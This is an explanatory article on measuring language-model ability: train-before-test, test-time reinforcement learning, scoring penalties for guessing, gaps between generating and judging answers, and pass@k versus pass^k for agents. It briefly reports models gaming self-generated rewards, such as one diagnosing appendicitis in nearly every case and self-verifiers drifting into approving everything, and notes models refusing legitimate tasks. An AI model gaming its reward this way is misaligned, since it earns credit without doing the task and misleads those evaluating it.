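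Fine-tuning could have forced the models into an artificial ranking. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark ranking afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The shared ranking therefore existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this weaker agreement because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

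Agreement between rankings is weaker evidence when the models differ greatly in size. The largest had 14 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest, and almost any sound test should put those two in the same order. After the task training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the computing power used to train the models. The best commercial models are much closer together, so their rankings might not agree nearly as well.

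The method can also remove differences that matter to users. If one developer has trained a model thoroughly on medical cases, giving every competitor the same training would erase much of its lead, even though a hospital that wants to use a model as it comes would benefit from that lead. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their result as a model's potential after adaptation and use ordinary testing to measure its readiness for use. Potential matters more to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data.

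Train-before-test also costs more than ordinary testing, and many recent benchmarks have no training examples. Some companies make it hard for customers to fine-tune their best models, so an outside evaluator often can't apply the method to the models people most want to compare.

### Practice without the answers

Another problem is that an evaluator could change the result of a comparison by choosing different training examples. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

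Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question mainly teaches the model what a response should look like. The model then practises on the test questions without their answers. It produces 32 responses to each question, and the training treats the most common answer as correct. If 15 responses give the answer 22, nine give 18 and the rest vary, the training makes the model more likely to answer 22, whether or not that is right.

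The single labelled example can be essential. Without it, a small general-purpose model training on MIMIC-CDM, a set of hospital cases, learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses. Those responses earned the reward because they nearly always agreed with each other, but only 25% were correct.

Wang and Heckel applied the full method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions averaged 27.07 points above the base model. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern was similar for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

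DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a lead. Its developers had trained it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Wang and Heckel take this lead as a sign that distillation from a strong model can improve reasoning in ways that practice on the test does not. The exception also makes the main result more credible, because a method that pushed every model to the same score would have erased the lead.

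Practising on the test questions sounds like the contamination that evaluators try to prevent. To check whether the models were just adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 (250 questions) and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half. This check used models with at most 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't directly cover the 7-billion-parameter comparison.

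The check also doesn't show whether the base model learned to reason better during practice. Both halves contain the same kind of problem, so learning mathematics would raise both scores, just as learning the format would. The training uses only the model's own answers and one labelled example, so it can't teach the model facts it lacks. But it can make the model use successful lines of reasoning more often, which some people would call a gain in ability. Testing the model on different mathematical tasks, without further practice, would help show how far the improvement carries over.

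I think the figure of 27.07 for the gap before practice is less certain than it looks. The scores before practice came from the models' original papers, while Wang and Heckel ran the later tests themselves and limited each response to 3,072 tokens (words or parts of words). In one set of Llama models, the base model's score on MATH-500 rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5% after practice, while a fine-tuned version's score fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because the base model improved, but the fine-tuned model's lower score may partly reflect the different test conditions. Testing every model under the same conditions before and after practice would remove this doubt.

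All of these are small models working on mathematics, where many responses can share one exact answer. Two working programs can look completely different, so majority voting is a poor guide for code, as Wang and Heckel acknowledge. Their results are good evidence that published gains from reasoning training can come mostly from familiarity with the task, but they don't show that this holds for today's largest models or for long tasks with tools.

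The clinical test shows the opposite error, a score that is too low because the model has had no practice. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86% on the hospital cases after practice, and two Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of the human doctors in an earlier study. However, the models received all the patient information at once, whereas doctors have to decide which examinations and tests to order. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while the earlier kind of train-before-test took 32 times as long.

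### Making guesses cost points

Some test-taking habits raise a model's score only because of the scoring rule. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model scores highest by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models produce plausible but false statements partly because training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In a medical example from Kapoor and colleagues, always guessing raises accuracy on multiple-choice questions but makes a model worse at supporting doctors' decisions.

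Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. Let t be the required confidence. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a required confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%.

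Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 35.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | −60 | 25 |
| 9 | −300 | −35 |

Model A scores higher than Model B under the usual rule and lower under all the others. With a penalty of 9, even Model B would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question, because its answers are right only 85% of the time. Both models should answer less often as the penalty rises, so a fair test would state the penalty in the prompt and run each model again at each level. The table uses the same answers for every rule to show the effect of the rule alone.

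The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A wrong suggestion may do little harm to someone looking for ideas, but a wrong drug dose can do serious harm. An evaluator who reports scores under only one penalty makes that choice for every reader. It is better to publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can calculate a score for their own use.

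Developers can build the same incentive into training. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, says a model should answer when its chance of being right is high enough for the stated penalty, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. He calls this behavioural calibration and argues that the later stages of training currently work against it by treating "I don't know" as no better than an error.

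Another option is to have the model state its confidence as a number and to reward accurate numbers. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

y − (y − q)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36, the highest average possible at that chance. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward equals the square of the true chance, so the model increases its reward by finding better answers and can't maximize it by choosing wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them.

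This calculation shows what the reward favours but does not show how well training would work, and Vempala describes his own work as entirely theoretical. A model could also learn to judge how confident it should be on familiar test questions and remain overconfident elsewhere, so evaluators would need to check its stated confidence on kinds of task its training did not include.

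## Testing understanding as well as output

Practice in one test format may not help a model in another, so an evaluator can also check a score by testing the same skill in several formats. A person who can write a good summary can usually pick a good one from several poor ones and answer questions about it. Examiners rely on this when they infer a whole skill from one kind of task. Since 2023, several studies have found that this inference is less reliable for generative models.

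### The Generative AI Paradox

People usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it. Most readers, for example, can follow a novel they could not write. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that this order need not hold for models, because developers train them directly to reproduce expert work, which encourages understanding only where it helps with that goal.

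For a task t, let g be performance at producing answers and u performance at understanding them. The hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a margin large enough to matter. In words, a person who produces work as good as the model's should understand such work clearly better than the model does. A model that scores higher on understanding than on producing can still fit the hypothesis, as long as equally productive people understand even more.

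West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model chooses the right answer from several candidates. In interrogative evaluation, it answers questions about a finished piece of work.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading, summarising, common sense and logical inference. Paid online workers judged whether the written answers were acceptable. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing the right answer from a set of options. Both models showed this pattern on seven datasets.

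The gap grew when the wrong candidates were more plausible. On XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries, GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the wrong ones came from unrelated articles. When the wrong ones contained subtle errors, it chose correctly 19% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among five or fewer options. But GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries itself, from altered versions of the articles, while people had written the correct ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from a preference for its own style rather than a failure to notice errors.

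For images, the team used Midjourney to produce pictures and a separate model, OpenCLIP, to choose which of two pictures matched a description. In the hard pairs below, both pictures came from the same description, but one contained a mistake. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 50% in the last two columns.

| Source of descriptions | Midjourney succeeded | People chose correctly | OpenCLIP chose correctly |
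|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0 | 85.7 | 63.5 |
| PaintSkill | 80.4 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2 | 94.0 | 69.0 |
| DrawBench | 62.6 | 100 | 69.0 |

People also did better on questions about Midjourney's pictures, answering 96–98% correctly, compared with 85–91% for the best version of BLIP-2, an image-reading model, and 56–74% for Google's chatbot Bard.

These results show that the image readers of 2023 were worse than people, but are weak evidence for the paradox. Midjourney and the image readers were separate models, so the tests could not show whether one model understood its own output. West and colleagues also assumed that ordinary people would produce worse images than Midjourney, but did not measure this.

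The pattern was reversed on one kind of writing task. When GPT-4 had to meet exact constraints, such as writing a ten-word sentence with given words in the third, seventh and tenth positions, it was often better at checking its sentences than at writing them. West and colleagues suggest this is because such constraints are easy to check but hard to satisfy.

### Solving a question and marking the answers

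People who use a model to grade other models' work may assume that it can judge answers reliably because it can solve the questions. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 905 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 each answered the questions, wrote a marking guide, and used it to mark answers without seeing the official ones. The researchers marked all the answers by hand for comparison.

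The table shows the results in percent. The last two columns, calculated from the study's counts, cover only questions that the marking model had itself answered correctly.

| Model | Questions solved | Answers judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 80 | 79 | 20 |
| PaLM-2 | 66 | 70 | 91 | 84 |

PaLM-2 accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, although it appears to be better at judging answers than at solving problems. It was correct on 78% of the judgements behind the last two columns. A marker that approved every answer would have been correct on 84%, because most of the answers were right.

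GPT-4 was too strict a judge, rejecting about a fifth of the right answers to questions it could solve. Many of its mistakes were on answers from Vicuna, a weaker model that often answered the question and then invented new ones. GPT-4 correctly judged 64% of Vicuna's answers, but 87–88% of GPT-3.5's and PaLM-2's, which matches its own score as a solver. The paradox was therefore small when the answers were well formed.

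Oh and colleagues also looked at questions that the marking model had got wrong but another model had answered correctly. GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 of the other model's answers. It may have recognised answers it could not produce, as a person may recognise an actor's name they cannot recall. But all 45 answers were correct, so a habit of saying "correct" would produce the same result. To distinguish recognition from this habit, an evaluator also needs the model's verdicts on wrong answers to the same questions.

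### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam can test a person's grasp of a whole concept. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake when defining, writing or judging haiku. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways, so a few well-chosen questions can detect any of these misunderstandings.

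To state this exactly, let an interpretation f label every statement or example relevant to a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of test items for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

The conclusion follows only if f is an interpretation that a person might hold. A model with some other interpretation could answer every item in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. An exam with good construct validity for people may therefore lack it for models.

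The team used definitions as the keystone, on the view that a person who can define a concept clearly has understood it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- They classified examples, for instance by deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme.
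- They generated new examples that met stated constraints.
- They edited an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

The published failure rates after a model gives a correct definition are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The models got about 27.5% of the classifying questions wrong, but the published rate doubles this so that random guessing would score 1. The table gives undoubled failure rates in percent, averaged over the seven models.

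| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The hardest format differed between domains. Game theory had the lowest failure rate for classifying and by far the highest for generating, while the psychological biases showed the opposite pattern. The instructions probably explain part of this. A game theory task could ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can gain without another losing). A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail to build the table. Each model also produced only one game per concept, so its failure rate for generating in game theory is based on at most nine answers.

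The psychological labels were less clear-cut. Three psychologists read each post from a Reddit forum and decided by majority whether its writer showed a particular bias. Some of the models' "errors" on these posts may be reasonable disagreements.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, and later judged them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted its original labels in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30%, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. A model that passes this test may still be wrong about the concept, since it can make the same mistake both times.

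An automated version started with questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and also wrote a subtly wrong answer to each. It then graded both sets of answers, and about 31% of its grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because a model can also grade its own mistakes as correct. That holds only if every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, but an ambiguous question or an arithmetic slip could also cause one.

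### Whether people would do better

These studies give little evidence of how a matched group of people would do on the same tasks. West and colleagues did measure people's choices, but they recruited from a pool of 130 workers who had passed a screening test. For the language tasks, they counted the majority vote of three workers. If three people are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time, so some of the human lead may come from voting. The team did not test people on questions about their own writing because it assumed they would be nearly perfect.

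Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that people who understand a concept would be unlikely to make, but did not measure a human failure rate. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, which is a serious problem for using a definition as the keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues did try a stricter test, which also required correct answers to several classification questions, but passing it predicted correct use of the concept only modestly better than a correct definition alone.

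The post also criticises the paper for doubling error rates. It halves all three columns to correct for this, but the paper had doubled only the classification column, so the post's figure of about 20% for generating and editing is too low. The post's author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

One question format can also be harder than another for everyone. A multiple-choice question with obviously wrong options is easier than writing an answer, but one with subtly wrong options can be harder. Adjusting for guessing does not remove this difference. A gap between a model's scores in two formats is therefore informative only if comparable people show a smaller gap or none.

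The failure rates above come from models released by early 2025, so they are poor estimates for the best models of late 2026. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3-mini suggests that models trained to reason at length contradict themselves less. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, even though it contradicted itself less often.

*TempoBench* (2025) found a related gap in leading models, which carried out the steps of a process with 75–96% accuracy but did poorly at identifying which conditions had been necessary for an outcome. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the necessary conditions, but roughly half the conditions they named were unnecessary. With extended reasoning, models named fewer unnecessary conditions but found only about 52% of the necessary ones.

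### Models that read and make images

Some newer models both interpret and produce images, which allows a fairer test than pairing Midjourney with a separate image reader. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 646 questions that a model can answer in either text or an image. For example, a model might have to name a novel's author or produce a picture of that author. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

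The table shows the percentage of questions that two of these models answered correctly in each form.

| Question type | Bagel, text | Bagel, image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, text | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 94.6 | 62.6 |
| Counting | 17.0 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Following instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |

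The models mostly understood more than they could produce, the opposite of what the paradox's slogan suggests. Instructions for editing a picture were the only case where both models did better with images. These results don't refute the formal hypothesis, because the study had no human group for comparison, and people can also name many authors whose faces they could not draw.

*GIR-Bench* (2025) describes a similar failure to use knowledge when generating images. A model could draw New York's Charging Bull statue when the prompt named it, but not when it had to work out the subject from a description. The paper suggests that the cause may be the narrow connection between the language and image parts of many models, along with training data that pairs finished descriptions with finished pictures without the steps between them.

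Wang and colleagues tested the connection between interpreting and producing images by teaching three models about 100 new or deliberately altered associations, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. Training a model to interpret images in the new way barely changed the images it produced, and training it to produce images in the new way barely changed its interpretations. They held back only a fifth of the examples for testing, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In later work, *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) also describes persistent gaps between the two abilities and limited transfer from producing images to understanding them. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared more than 30 combined models with the image-reading models they were built on, and found that generation helps understanding on some tasks and harms it on others.

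### Training answers and judgements to agree

Developers can try to close the gap by training a model until its answers and judgements agree. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) starts from an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

A model that always replied "correct" when checking its own answers would agree with all of them. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, and in other tasks had the model choose between two texts in random order, so guessing would give 50% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with its own answers 76% of the time, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, did so 60% of the time.

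Their training method collects answers and judgements from the model, keeps the pairs that agree, and fine-tunes the model on them. It needs no answer key and can be repeated. Agreement between Alpaca-30B's answers and judgements rose from 60% to 93%. The quality of its answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its judgements by 6.3%, averaged over six tasks.

Filtering for agreement improves the training data only if the model rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that it approves 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. About 90% of the approved answers are right. If the model approves every wrong answer, because the same misconception affects both its answering and its judging, only about 65% of the approved answers are right, compared with 70% before filtering.

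*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter goal, that the more likely a model is to give an answer, the more likely it should be to approve it, across a whole range of candidate answers. Its training method raised the correlation between these two likelihoods by an average of 31.8 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect, in models with two or three billion parameters.

Agreement could rise while accuracy fell. When Gemma-2-2B had to find words that could replace another word in a sentence, the correlation rose from 58.4 to 76.6. But when right words were separated from wrong ones by how likely the model was to produce them, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

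A model may also give one right answer rarely simply because people seldom use it. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but helium is a far more common example. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this with the approximation

log(v / (1 − v)) ≈ log p − log q,

where v is the probability that the model approves an answer, p the probability that it gives the answer when asked for a right one, and q the probability that it gives it when asked for a wrong one. Suppose p is 0.4 for helium and 0.002 for oganesson, while q is 0.004 and 0.00002. The ratio p/q is 100 for both, so the model should be equally willing to approve them.

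Subtracting each answer's general likelihood removes part of the apparent inconsistency. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, this raised the correlation in Gemma-2-9B from 16.3 to 44.0 without any training.

In the study's main comparison, training with the correction raised the correlation from 35.5 to 62.8 on IFEval, and from 22.4 to 76.3 for Gemma-4-31B on the programming test HumanEval. The HumanEval gain is overstated because the starting figure uses a correction that suited the untrained model badly. With a better correction, the untrained model scored 38.5, which makes the gain almost 38 points. The training did not make the models worse at judging, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that it improves the single answer a user would normally receive.

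Other developers use reinforcement learning to train models both to solve problems and to judge their own answers. *FABSVer* (2026) describes a method for mathematics that gives a model one reward for a correct solution and another for correctly judging its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) either trains judging before solving or alternates the two. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large language model whose developers add training in judging when progress at solving stalls, and reports that this sped up training and improved answers.

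The risk is greater when a model's own verdicts determine its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains how such a model can drift into approving almost everything. Poor answers then earn high rewards, and training no longer pushes the model to improve. Agreement is also easier to train than understanding, so a high agreement rate does not prove that a model understands its answers.

### Testing one skill in four ways

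An evaluator can combine these methods to test a single skill, such as assigning costs to the right accounting year. Suppose a company pays £12,000 on 1 October for a year's insurance, and its accounting year ends on 31 December. Three months of cover fall in that year, so £3,000 is an expense for that year and the other £9,000 carries over to the next.

1. Write about 100 cases and prepare four versions of each, with different names and amounts so that one version doesn't give away the answer to another. Run each version in a separate conversation.
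2. For producing, have the model work out the expense and write the accounting entry.
3. For choosing, show it finished entries, half right and half wrong. Match their length and style, include realistic mistakes from both people and models, and put them in random order. Record how often it accepts right and wrong entries separately.
4. For explaining, ask it to state the rule and then answer questions about its own entry. If the policy had begun on 1 November, for example, the expense would have been £2,000.
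5. For applying, put the payment among other invoices in a full set of accounts, without saying which rule matters.
6. Give the same tasks to people who produce entries about as well as the model does, and compare their results in the other three formats. Report individual scores, not a majority vote.

The evaluator should compare formats case by case. If the model produces the right entry but chooses wrongly in 20 of 100 cases, and chooses correctly but produces a wrong entry in five, the gap is 15 points with a standard error of about 4.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the matched people show the same gap, choosing is probably just the harder task. If they show no gap, the model's own entries overstate how well it can check someone else's.

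## Measuring the best case and the usual case

The accounting test above gives a model one try at each version of a case, but the same model might answer differently on a second try. Agents vary even more, because one early choice can change everything that follows. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, describes three runs of one agent on the same task. One run scored zero, while another completed the stage in ERPNext, a business management program, before stalling.

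One run per task can't show whether a model is able to do the task or whether it will do it reliably, because a single failure or success may be luck. A programmer who can test each attempt and throw away the failures mostly cares whether the model can succeed at all, while a shop that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs it to succeed every time.

### One success or all of them

Evaluators use two measures based on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o solved about 61% of its retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was only about 25%.

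If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas go through every group of k attempts that could be drawn from the n, and work out the share with at least one success or with nothing but successes.

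If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its estimated chance of success in a single attempt is 30%. The 10 attempts can form 252 different groups of five, and 21 of those contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. They can also form 45 different pairs, and 3 of those contain two successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding in both of two attempts is about 7%.

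Putting the observed rate of 0.3 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k gives 83% and 9%, but the observed rate is uncertain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut makes pass^k too high on average, while the formulas above are right on average. They also warn against reading too much into a row of failures. If every attempt fails, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, yet an agent with a true success rate of 25% fails ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

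The evaluator must calculate both measures for each task and then average over tasks. For example, one agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while another solves every task half of the time. Both score about 50% with one run per task. Over five attempts, the first agent solves 50% of the tasks at least once and the same 50% every time. The second solves 97% at least once and 3% every time.

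Repeated attempts also can't replace a larger set of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as independent, but 7.3 points when they accounted for the attempts coming from only 20 tasks.

### How far apart the two measures are

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with the same average would have solved about 88% at least once in five tries and about 0.5% in all five. The agent solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, and its results on the rest varied by chance from try to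 try.

Leaderboards usually show the result of a single full run. An agent's best and worst scores across ten such runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, so an improvement of two or three points measured in a single run may be noise.

More recent models show the same pattern on office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times (its pass^20). Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times.

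The pass^20 figures are probably too high. With exactly 20 attempts per task, pass^20 should be the share of tasks solved every time, but 10.93% of 507 is not a whole number of tasks. The team seems to have used the shortcut of raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task solved 19 times out of 20 a credit of 36% instead of zero. But 20 successes in a row is a severe standard, since an agent needs a success rate of almost 97% per try to have an even chance of meeting it.

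Milletarì and Kundu used the same office tasks to compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the single-try success rate by 4 to 15 points across the five kinds of business. With five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost disappeared. Training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. That helps users, but someone who saw only the single-try score could think the model had learned to solve new kinds of tasks.

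### When attempts affect each other

Both formulas assume that every attempt starts fresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. An agent that has already refunded a customer by mistake faces a different task on its second try. The paper also says that the cost of a success must include the failed attempts and the effort of reviewing them. At a 30% success rate and $2 per attempt, a success costs about $6.67, not counting review.

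Attempts can also succeed or fail together because they share the same conditions, a problem that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyses. Suppose an agent depends on a web service that works on half of all days. The agent succeeds 60% of the time on good days and never on bad ones, so its overall success rate is 30%. Five attempts on five randomly chosen days have an 83% chance of at least one success, but five attempts on one randomly chosen day have only a 49% chance. The chance that two attempts both succeed rises from 9% to 18% when they fall on the same day. An evaluator who runs every attempt in one afternoon may therefore misjudge both measures, and should spread the attempts over several days.

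### What holds a score down

Repeated attempts show a model's best case only under the conditions of the test. Elicitation means choosing prompts, tools, budgets and sometimes extra training to bring out the model's best performance.

A small budget can end an attempt before the agent has finished. Evaluators keep budgets low because they have hundreds of tasks to run, whereas a single ambitious demonstration can cost thousands of dollars. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside any best-case result. Evaluators can also run a sample of tasks at two or three budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

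The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, an open coding model, in two scaffolds on the same tasks. It solved 63.5% of them in a minimal scaffold the team had written and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained with R2E-Gym, did slightly better there than in the minimal scaffold. An evaluator who had tried only R2E-Gym would have thought the two models were about equal.

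Even one setting can have a large effect on a model's score. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and evaluators sometimes set it to zero to make results repeatable. In R2E-Gym, setting it to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 34.4% to 19.2%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. The scores still varied about as much from run to run as before.

A model may also refuse a legitimate task, perhaps because it resembles a forbidden one, and the grader counts the refusal as an ordinary failure. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 10, its ability under that setup lies between 60% and 70%. The evaluator can show this range by counting refusals separately.

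Some errors in a test come from the machines running it. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts ended in a machine error. Without limits, 0.5% did, and the score was 6 points higher.

Fewer machine errors explain only part of that gain. Tripling the allowance cut the errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further cut errors by only 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages. A machine with little memory fails during the installation, before the model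 has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and can finish within the limit.

Both setups are valid, but they reward different approaches, so evaluators should report the limits with the other test conditions. Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match.

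Technical problems can change which tasks count toward a score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on those 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 67% to 71% on all 500.

### Whether a ranking belongs to the model or the scaffold

If scaffolds have such large effects, a leaderboard of agents may say little about the models inside them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested this with almost 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They divided the variation in results according to its source. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

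V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(t × s)).

V_M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT is the variation from some models doing better on particular tasks, V_MS is the variation from some models working better with particular scaffolds, and V_R is the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of similar tasks and scaffolds would give the same ranking of the models.

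Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except V_MS/s. If V_MS is as large as V_M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67 even with infinitely many tasks. Five scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.83.

Hardy and colleagues found that the benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994. For the models alone, the values ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised these lower values by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test, only from 0.148 to 0.153.

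These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds and many combinations were missing, but the practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. A company choosing a finished product can use a leaderboard of complete agents if it will use the same scaffold. Someone comparing the underlying models should run each one in several scaffolds before paying for more tasks.

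### Choosing the best answer without knowing it

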